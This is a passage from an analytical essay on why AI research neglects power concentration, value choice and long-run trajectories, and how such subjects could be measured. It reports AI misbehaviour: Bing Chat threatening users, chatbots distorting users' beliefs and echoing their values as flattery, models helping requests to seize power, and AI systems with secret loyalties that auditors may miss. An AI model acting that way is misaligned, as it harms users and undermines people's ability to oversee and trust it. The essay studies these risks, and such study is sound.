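Some of the neglected subjects are new, and a field needs time to form. Nobody could study how an army of AI systems might obey a single official until such systems looked feasible. Newness can't be the whole explanation, because detailed usage logs are also recent and researchers began to analyse them almost immediately. But a large dataset may help a new field grow faster, in which case the other subjects will catch up later.

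Research on power can also do harm or make enemies. A detailed account of how a small group might seize a state with AI could help such a group, and a researcher who names a likely culprit may lose access to officials, be dismissed as partisan or offend her employer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites a study in which the large majority of computer science faculty at the universities examined had received money from big technology companies or worked for them. Strategy researchers are a different group, but many also depend on AI companies for data, jobs or donations.

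Official mandates may also affect which questions get attention. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among its concerns. It says it considers how severe a risk is, whether it threatens national security and whether advanced AI makes it much worse. AI-enabled tyranny could meet all those criteria, but a government body is badly placed to investigate how its own government might become tyrannical.

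Even a student who wants to work on these subjects may find no job and no supervisor. This shortage could explain the neglect, but it is hard to separate from measurability, since funders may have created few posts because they can't tell good work from bad. The lack of measurable results would then cause the neglect indirectly, by keeping jobs and supervisors scarce.

Other people have considered these questions and decided not to work on them. Some want to postpone them, like the commenter who asked Wei Dai which philosophical problems couldn't wait until after we have an advanced AI system that accepts correction. Others think the questions don't matter much. The same commenter suspected that many problems on any list of neglected ones would be there "for good reason". If these people are right, their choices don't reflect a bias.

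### Measurable harms with little coverage

Being easy to measure is not enough to make a risk a popular subject. Environmental harm is also among the risks that AI policy documents cover least, even though a data centre's electricity and water use are much easier to measure than its owner's political influence. This may be partly because general laws on energy and water already apply to data centres. Another possible reason is that strict rules would be costly for AI companies and for governments that want them to build. The same interests could keep power concentration off the agenda, whether or not anyone could measure it.

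Company researchers also give little attention to the effects of AI products after release, although companies have plenty of data on those effects. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which sometimes became aggressive and even threatened users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that had led to them. Outside researchers couldn't study those decisions properly because Microsoft kept the data private. The question itself was not especially hard to measure.

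Discrimination is a third case that measurability doesn't easily explain. Researchers have published many studies of biased AI systems, but Jacob Helberg, an adviser on technology and geopolitics, dismissed policy on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" for lack of "massive evidence". People can ask for more evidence however much already exists, so the demand may reflect opposition to a policy more than a gap in the data.

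### Attention to loss of control came before the data

The risk of people losing control of AI is hard to measure, but it has received far more attention than power concentration. In the discussion of legible problems, Wei Dai dated the start of serious debate about existential risk from AI to two or three decades earlier, before the systems in question existed.

In Britain, government interest also came before much of the government's own data and led to its collection. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the AI Security Institute to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Sunak, they told him that AI was improving faster and faster and would greatly affect jobs, national security and the work of government. He announced the institute that November. The institute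 says it tested more than 30 advanced systems over the next two years.

There was more to measure by the time a later prime minister, Andy Burnham, made human control of AI a diplomatic aim. On 30 November 2026, he called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control. The compact would also cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for public benefit.

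Faisal reports that the AI Security Institute's letter briefing Burnham on the risks included Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Figures like that may have made the danger seem more urgent. But the institute's directors also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They treated the lack of evidence as a reason to worry, the opposite of the attitude Casper and colleagues criticise.

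A subject can attract attention without much data if influential people warn about it, as the heads of the leading AI companies did with loss of control. They are less likely to campaign for research on power concentration, since their own companies would be among its main subjects. This fits the explanation based on interests better than the one based on measurability, although a single comparison can't settle the matter. Loss of control is also a more familiar idea, and people can warn about it without accusing anyone of planning to seize power.

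### The opposite charge from AlgorithmWatch

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp complain that talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from current harms. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had directed to AI safety research. They also point out that Open Philanthropy funded a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy.

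Müller and Spielkamp think distant risks get attention partly because of a style of reasoning that multiplies small probabilities by enormous stakes. On this reasoning, an action with even a 1 per cent chance of affecting almost endless future generations has a higher expected value than anything that affects only people alive today. They object that the 1 per cent comes from opinion, unlike the odds of a coin toss, and that such calculations leave out moral claims that are hard to quantify, such as rights and dignity. They also think companies find distant risks convenient, because discussing them doesn't threaten current profits.

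Müller and Spielkamp do not want people to ignore the long term, and they list imbalances of power between companies, governments and communities among their main concerns. They also suspect that longtermists overlook dangers with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and that failure leaves humanity unable to deal with threats to its existence. If each of these three steps had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, rights violations would lead to the final outcome one time in eight. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so analysts may leave the sequence out and concentrate on a danger that is easier to model.

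This resembles streetlight bias, except that researchers are drawn to a neat model instead of a dataset. Superintelligence is easy to put into a formal argument even though nobody can observe it yet. Power concentration may be at a disadvantage in both respects, because researchers have little data on its extreme forms and no simple model of how it happens. Müller and Spielkamp acknowledge that their claim needs empirical research.

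Counts of attention only partly support the complaint that speculation has crowded out present harms. AI policy documents, most of them American, cover privacy, transparency and unreliable systems more than most other risks, so this doesn't seem to have happened there. The complaint may be fairer about philanthropy, but one large grant total doesn't establish that without a comparable figure for work on present harms.

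### How to separate the explanations

These cases show that measurable subjects can be neglected and that subjects with little data can become prominent. Measurability might still influence many individual choices about what to study, which would be enough for streetlight bias. A few examples can't reveal that influence, but a study comparing what researchers worked on before and after a large data release could.

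Suppose an organisation releases a large dataset on one topic. Over the next year, the number of papers on that topic rises from 40 to 70, while papers on a similar topic with no new data rise from 40 to 50. If the two topics would otherwise have grown equally, the release accounts for about 20 extra papers. Whether it drew work away from neglected subjects depends on what the people who wrote those papers worked on before. If they are economists who are new to AI, it did not, but if a quarter of the papers come from people who used to write about power concentration, it drew work away from that subject.

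The AI Security Institute's test results would be a poor choice of release because the institute tests for dangers that already worry people, and papers on those dangers might have multiplied anyway. A leak or court-ordered release would be better because its timing would depend less on what researchers already found interesting. The test could also be run in reverse if a company suddenly closed access to its data.

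The explanations also make different predictions about what would increase work on power concentration:

| Main reason for the neglect | If good data on power concentration appeared | If a funder created secure posts but no new data appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of data | Large increase | Small increase |
| The subject is new | Growth speeds up somewhat | Growth speeds up somewhat |
| Fear of harm or offence | Small increase | Larger increase, if the posts protect people from retaliation |
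| Few jobs and mentors | Small increase | Large increase |
| Deliberate postponement | Little change | Little change |
| Belief that it is unimportant | Increase only if the data changes people's minds | Small increase |

Two explanations could still produce the same result, and good data and new posts might appear at the same time. An experiment with grant reviewers would avoid these problems. Researchers could write invented proposals and randomly vary whether each one has a dataset, whether it might embarrass an AI company and whether the applicant has an experienced mentor. If reviewers gave higher scores to otherwise identical proposals when they came with data, that would be direct evidence that measurability affects funding. Reviewers may take more risks with imaginary money than with real money, so the researchers should also compare the results with a funder's past decisions.

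## Can power concentration, value choice and long-run trajectories be measured?

Some tests of why power concentration gets so little attention assume that researchers could collect good data on it. They can measure something about all three neglected subjects, but each presents a different obstacle. Researchers can observe signs of power concentration, but people trying to seize power will hide them, and nobody has yet seen the most extreme form of concentration. Value choice is partly about what people *ought* to do, which researchers can't settle by observing what people do. Long-run trajectories will have outcomes, but too late for anyone making decisions now to learn from them.

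### How concentrated is power now?

By some measures, power is still widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, no company earns as much as 1 per cent, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Researchers can update such figures every year, and a company earning 10 per cent of world GDP would be an obvious warning sign.

Economists often measure concentration within a market by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' shares:

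HHI = (share of company 1)² + (share of company 2)² + …

Four equal companies give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the index to business ties between AI companies from November 2022 to October 2026:

| Part of the supply chain | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
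|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 0.026 | 38.2 |

The paper concludes from these and other figures that the supply chain is highly concentrated. Yet a market of 18 equal companies is far from a monopoly. An index based on ties may also give a firm with many minor partners more weight than the only supplier of an essential machine.

A high concentration score would still be weak evidence of power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because it matters why concentration rose. A company may gain market share by making a better product or by buying its rivals. Measured concentration also depends on how economists define the market. Concentration has risen across most broad sectors of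 the American economy since the early 1980s, but in narrowly defined markets the median concentration index fell between 1994 and 2019.

One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues preferred a simpler figure, the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Most of the ten are now AI companies. The expert thought this was fairly conclusive evidence of centralisation, and calculated that if the accelerating trend continued for five more years, the other companies would make up only a quarter of the index. The expert also conceded that the rise might be a bubble. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so a crash could cut the top ten's share without changing who controls the most capable AI systems.

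### Warning signs of a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns about AI systems that obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. 80,000 Hours adds that an attacker could hack many military systems at once. Each of these routes to concentrated power suggests something to watch for.

| Route to a coup | Warning sign | Could outsiders see it now? |
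|---|---|---|
| Military AI systems obey one official | Training rules that put the official's orders above the law | Only if governments publish the rules |
| AI systems secretly serve a person or group | Auditors find a hidden loyalty, or developers refuse audits | Refusals, perhaps; a well-hidden loyalty, probably not |
| A few people control the best systems | A growing gap between the models a company uses and those it releases | Partly, if companies disclose it |
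| Attackers hack military systems | One country or company gains a large lead in cyberattack skills | Partly, from tests of AI systems |

Finding no warning signs may not be very reassuring. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a military AI system has a secret loyalty, and their audit would detect such a loyalty 30 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent. With a 90 per cent detection rate, it would fall to about 1 per cent. Researchers can estimate the detection rate now by planting loyalties in test models and asking auditors to find them, though a real conspirator might hide a loyalty better than the researchers do.

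The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory signal danger, from indications, which are documented evidence of those behaviours. The distinction also applies to coups. The table above lists indicators. A possible indication is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. People can learn from this dispute, but a single case isn't enough to calculate a trend.

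Researchers can already test one safeguard, AI models' refusal to help people take power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of those in which somebody else would lose power without the user gaining any, and 23.6 per cent of those in which the user would take power from somebody else. In that last group, refusals rose from 13.8 per cent when the victim was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society, but the models still gave some help with more than half of the requests aimed at a society.

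These results measure how readily models help, not how concentrated power has become. Each request was a single message that named no particular method, and the team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Refusals may also reflect general caution, since the models refused about a fifth of control requests that wouldn't shift anyone's power. A group that had trained its own model to obey it would face no refusals.

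### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people, and will have less reason to if AI can replace people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Competition would push companies and states to replace people with AI even if nobody wanted the final result.

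Kulveit and colleagues propose several things to track:

- AI's share of GDP, alongside the share that goes to labour
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much those systems spend without supervision
- the proportion of widely consumed culture that people create
- the role of AI in lawmaking, the courts and the security forces

Labour has received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be noticeable. But economic growth could hide its significance. Suppose annual output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share drops from 60 to 10 per cent. Total wages rise from 60 to 100, so workers are richer, even though the economy depends far less on them. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, makes a similar point about politics in an interview presented by Qureshi. She thinks elections might continue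 but stop mattering, which researchers could not detect by counting elections or voters.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they lack outside reference points for many of these measures. Nobody knows whether danger begins when AI makes a tenth of major corporate decisions or nine-tenths. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to citizens, but they still need human soldiers and officials.

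*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but says that a score would depend on judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. It also treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain influence. A full measure of power would therefore face the same obstacles as measuring values and long-run trajectories.

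An early decline in labour's share might also reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If mass unemployment led to unrest that stopped AI development, the decline might not lead to disempowerment.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Data about individual users is much easier to get, at least for the companies that serve them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team was interested in every form of disempowerment, but privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they studied a form they could observe there. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to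 the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the team mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, such as when a user asked Claude to script every message to a romantic partner. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The team also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as users writing that they regretted sending a message.

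| What may be distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also varied by subject, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. The overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers signed up, even if the risk to other users stayed the same.

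Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The team could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

The figures are rough. They cover only one company's chatbot, and the researchers couldn't see whether users regretted anything after the conversation ended. The AI rater came within one level of human ratings over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" rating would count as close even when a human chose "severe". The team also reasonably excluded users with evident malicious intent, since Claude shouldn't empower them, but this probably removed anyone openly using Claude to gain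 power illegitimately.

### Does harm to users add up to a loss of power?

The study defines personal disempowerment separately from political power. A prisoner can count as empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values within its limits. A whole population could therefore count as empowered while a dictator made every important decision. Conversely, thousands of people could send messages they regretted without any change in who governs them.

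Whether individual harms add up depends partly on whether they push in the same direction. Suppose chatbots determine how 10,000 people vote. If each person is equally likely to vote for either of two candidates, the lead will typically be around 100 votes. If the chatbots push everyone towards the same candidate, it will be 10,000. The number of people affected is the same in both cases, so the measured rate of harm would be too.

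Martorell and colleagues looked for a common direction of bias across models by comparing requests in which people on the American and Chinese sides tried to take power from each other, or simply to weaken each other. Models from both countries tended to refuse less often when the American side would lose, by at most 1.7 percentage points. Even so, a small bias shared by many models could affect the distribution of power more than a larger number of errors that cancel out.

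Society could also lose control without any individual being harmed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity differs from smaller groups because it has no central authority or explicit goals, and that it could lose control through many individually sensible local decisions to delegate. If 10,000 companies let AI choose their suppliers and every manager was pleased with the result, a study of individual users would find no disempowerment, even though humans would have less influence over the economy.

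Sharma and colleagues suggest one link between the two levels. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI distorts its partners' judgements, a growing share of important work will express values that nobody really holds. To test this, researchers would have to spend months following people who make consequential decisions, and check their work as well as their chats. The Claude study is useful evidence about harm to users, but without such follow-up it is only weak evidence about society's loss of power.

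### Which values models express and which they should

The values Claude expresses in conversation are easy to count. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. It defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence Claude's reply. Using Claude models to label these values, it found 3,307 distinct ones. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 per cent of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent.

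Human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8 per cent of the time, although the team warns that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies. But even an accurate count, like any survey of models' values, does not show which values Claude ought to express. For example, the team found a few rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", and called them undesirable. That judgement was surely right, but it did not come from the data. The team also found that Claude repeated the user's own value in about a fifth of supportive exchanges, and left open whether this was appropriate responsiveness or flattery. More counting would not settle that question without a view of how an assistant should treat people who may be mistaken.

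Another approach is to ask the public. Huang had earlier led *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), in which about a thousand Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. The researchers then trained a model to follow the resulting rules. This gives ordinary people some influence, but somebody has to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

Suppose 700 participants belong to one group and 300 to another. Rule A has the support of 90 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one, or 690 people in total. Rule B has the support of 62 per cent of each group, or 620 people. Rule A wins a simple vote, but only rule B passes if a rule needs a majority in both groups. We can't determine from the votes which method is fairer, whether Americans should choose rules for a model that people use in Kenya, or whether a popular rule would violate somebody's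 rights.

The AI Pluralism Index in *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) rates developers on participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability, to show how far the people affected by AI can shape it. A developer could use it to find out that users in some countries have no influence. But the index is based on the assumption that wider participation is better, so someone who thinks elected governments or moral experts should decide would want a different one.

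Facts still matter to these arguments. If a company claims that everyone shares its values, a survey can prove it wrong. Someone who believes the majority should decide can use a good poll to find out what the majority wants. But someone who thinks rights should limit majorities could accept every figure in the poll and still deny that the majority's preference should decide the matter.

### Splitting up a claim about permanence

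Claims about the distant future can seem impossible to test. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he wrote that one of the weakest points of his case was the claim that advanced AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as any event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future, not only its values. For example, if four sets of values each have a 25 per cent chance of prevailing, an event that raises one of them to 97 per cent has locked it in. The paper argues that AI able to do everything people can do would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues fixed values for millions of years. Researchers can already test something about each of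 the several parts of this argument.

| Part of the argument | What researchers can test now | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can store detailed values without loss | Error rates in storage and computation | Whether stored values would cover new moral problems |
| AI systems can adopt the intended values | Whether current systems follow set values under pressure | Whether the results apply to more capable systems |
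| The systems will keep those values | Whether systems drift during long tasks, compared with freshly reset copies | Very slow or unforeseen kinds of drift |
| A dominant institution can prevent disruption | Why past regimes fell | Whether any institution would become dominant |

Storage is the easiest part to check. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted. If an institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it is about 0.001 per cent. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that one disaster could not destroy them all.

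History provides some evidence about disruption. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a world government would face no such enemies, and that AI systems wouldn't die of old age as dictators do. They cite one author's view that succession was the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would rule for only about four more years if nobody aged. Removing one cause of change may therefore add little stability while others remain.

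They are less certain about the values of AI systems than about storage or disruption, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Drift is therefore the most informative part to test, but the time scale is a serious problem. An institution with a constant risk of failure would need an annual risk of at most about one in ten million to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk was that low, observers would need about 28 million years of operation without a failure, combined across all the institutions they watched. With a thousand institutions, that would take 28,000 years. Simulations could run faster, but would leave out any threat that their designers hadn't thought of.

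The tests are also better at weakening the argument than at confirming it. If AI systems kept drifting from their original values despite every correction, long-term lock-in of chosen values would look much less feasible. This wouldn't necessarily be good news, because Finnveden and colleagues think that failing to control what AI systems value could end with those systems ruling the world. They argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, but whether anyone would attempt it depends on who holds power and what they want.

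### When a proxy replaces the question

New measures can draw attention to neglected questions. Before the Claude study, there was little data on how often chatbots might distort people's beliefs or choices. Other companies can now apply the study's published methods to their own products. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes what would be the first combined measure of how much power different groups have over AI. A government might respond to a measure that gets worse every year even if it ignored an essay about gradual loss of influence.

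The danger is that people will start to pursue the number itself. Kulveit and colleagues quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who warned that machine learning will make us better at getting "what we can measure" and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. A related problem, which economists call Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target.

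Users' approval ratings can be a misleading measure of how well an AI serves them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The team then tested a system that helps train Claude by scoring its replies. On prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering users, choosing the highest-scoring replies did not greatly increase or reduce disempowerment potential. So training need not make the problem worse, but the usual scores don't reliably correct it.

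Other measures could mislead in similar ways. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for how well people can understand the law. A government could respond by passing short, simple laws and letting AI systems decide the details. Tests of publicly available models might show that they refuse every request to help seize power, while a small group uses a private model that never refuses.

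A combined index can hide the most important change. For example, an index might average four scores: access to compute, the number of AI developers, transparency, and civilian control of military AI. If the first three each rise by 10 points and the last falls by 30, the average stays the same, although a coup may have become much easier. Publishing the separate scores would help, but somebody would still have to judge which matters most.

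These risks don't justify refusing to measure. New measures would probably help most in studying power concentration, because many of its warning signs are observable facts that companies and governments don't disclose. The measures will be most trustworthy while nobody has much reason to manipulate them. If a regulator fined companies for high disempowerment rates, a company could lower its rate by changing how it classifies conversations, and outside researchers would need access to the conversations to notice.

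## Does research make progress on questions with little data?

Research on the neglected subjects will rely heavily on argument, even with better measures of power and influence. If argument never makes progress on these subjects, researchers lose little by staying with questions that have data.

Progress could show in three ways: researchers make predictions that come true, other people adopt their concepts, or governments and companies change their decisions. Correct predictions are the best evidence that researchers have understood something, because mistaken ideas can spread and influence governments as readily as sound ones.

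### The record of macrostrategy

80,000 Hours bases its case for macrostrategy mostly on concepts and decisions. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom were among the first to argue that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and AI welfare is now on Anthropic's agenda. 80,000 Hours thinks macrostrategy also helped draw people into work on the risks of AI-assisted pandemics and the loss of human influence. Theory about the loss of influence then helped lead to the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, which produced data.

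The longest record belongs to the Future of Humanity Institute, which ran from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Sandberg's (2024) retrospective, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, lists ideas that the institute's researchers developed and others took up, such as "existential risk", the risk that humanity goes extinct or loses its long-term potential. He notes that people once sneered at many of the institute's topics, and that other groups were often working on them too.

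Effects on decisions are harder to trace. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020) while at the institute, advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk, and the British prime minister quoted the book in a speech to the UN General Assembly. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord also contributed to a major UN report that called for AI regulation, new international institutions and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues. These proposals resemble his own, but the UN might have made them without him, and they are only recommendations.

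Successful predictions are rarer. In a 1997 paper, Bostrom predicted that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. This forecast looks good given the rapid progress of AI in the 2020s, but it was about hardware, and nobody can say exactly when the hardware became sufficient without knowing how much computing a human brain does. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score, and that some precise ones can't be checked because the necessary information is private or nobody collects it any more.

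Bostrom wrote in 2006 that the institute focused on "questions that are amenable to analysis" and where new insights would be most valuable, which is close to Medawar's advice to study the most important soluble problems. Its successes are therefore weak evidence about whether research can make progress on questions the institute considered hopeless.

### What lists of successes leave out

Sandberg warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. His section on failures covers poor relations with the rest of the university and an informal structure that the institute outgrew, but no failed ideas. Other parts of the report contain possible examples. The institute spent much of its early effort on the ethics of human enhancement, then largely moved on around 2010 because the subject seemed likely to matter less than AI and global catastrophes. That may have been wise, but a full record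 would count the time spent on the earlier work against the institute's achievements.

Ten influential ideas would be a much more impressive record for an institute that had pursued 20 ideas than for one that had pursued 500, though a single idea might be valuable enough to justify the other 499. A fairer test would start with everything the institute tried. Somebody could find out what became of each of the 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books it produced between November 2005 and July 2007.

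Some failed ideas do harm. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predates macrostrategy as a field and warned of imminent global famine. India later adopted policies that, in many states, made sterilisation a condition of getting water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or a pay rise, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours considers the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful.

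*The Population Bomb* isn't solely to blame for what two governments did, but it would count as a great success if influence were the test of progress. Critics could refute it because it made a near-term prediction. A mistaken claim about the next thousand years would take much longer to refute.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Few studies have tested political forecasts over decades. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

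Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where a change occurred within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
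| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Wrong when they gave more than a 50% chance, specialists | 23% | 24% |
| Wrong when they gave more than a 50% chance, others | 45% | 27% |

The proliferation specialists were clearly more accurate than the other forecasters. Over 10 and 25 years, they also easily beat a formula that gave every country the same probability, even though the formula used the true average, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over other forecasters, but both groups beat the formula. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders than on proliferation.

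This is real evidence of long-range skill, but there isn't much of it. The five nuclear changes in the table involve only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the researchers asked about two of those countries in both years. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as proliferation specialists. Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-moving subjects with known causes to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and might have done better with more time.

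The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists put it at 5 per cent within 10 years and 11 per cent within 25, while the others put it at 13 and 18 per cent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened in the first ten years, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). For an event this rare, a single outcome can determine which group looks more accurate.

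### The existential risk tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast answers to 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. Some participants were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. On average, experts had given the following results a 24.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

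| AI result | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

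Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant, but it still didn't beat the trend formula.

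These questions were measurable, and several came with years of data, so the errors aren't evidence that scarce data makes forecasting fail. The errors are also a poor guide to whose long-run forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk. More questions will have answers in 2030, but the extinction forecasts run to 2100.

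### Probabilities without precedent

In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should not base decisions on such estimates.

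They see only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability. She can point to similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. She can also use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no such theory covers future technology and politics. Otherwise, she has to ask people to trust her judgement because of her record.

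Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't justify trust in this case, because a forecaster could have one and still habitually exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. For an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, their expected Brier scores differ by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, few events are rare enough for the two forecasts to differ, and it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell the forecasters apart reliably.

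That enormous number comes from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If her probabilities were right, the chance of that would be only 5 per cent, so we would have good reason to suspect that she exaggerates. A test of only rare events could therefore reveal exaggeration fairly quickly. But someone who passed it on floods and bank failures might still know nothing about AI, so the lack of similar events remains a serious problem.

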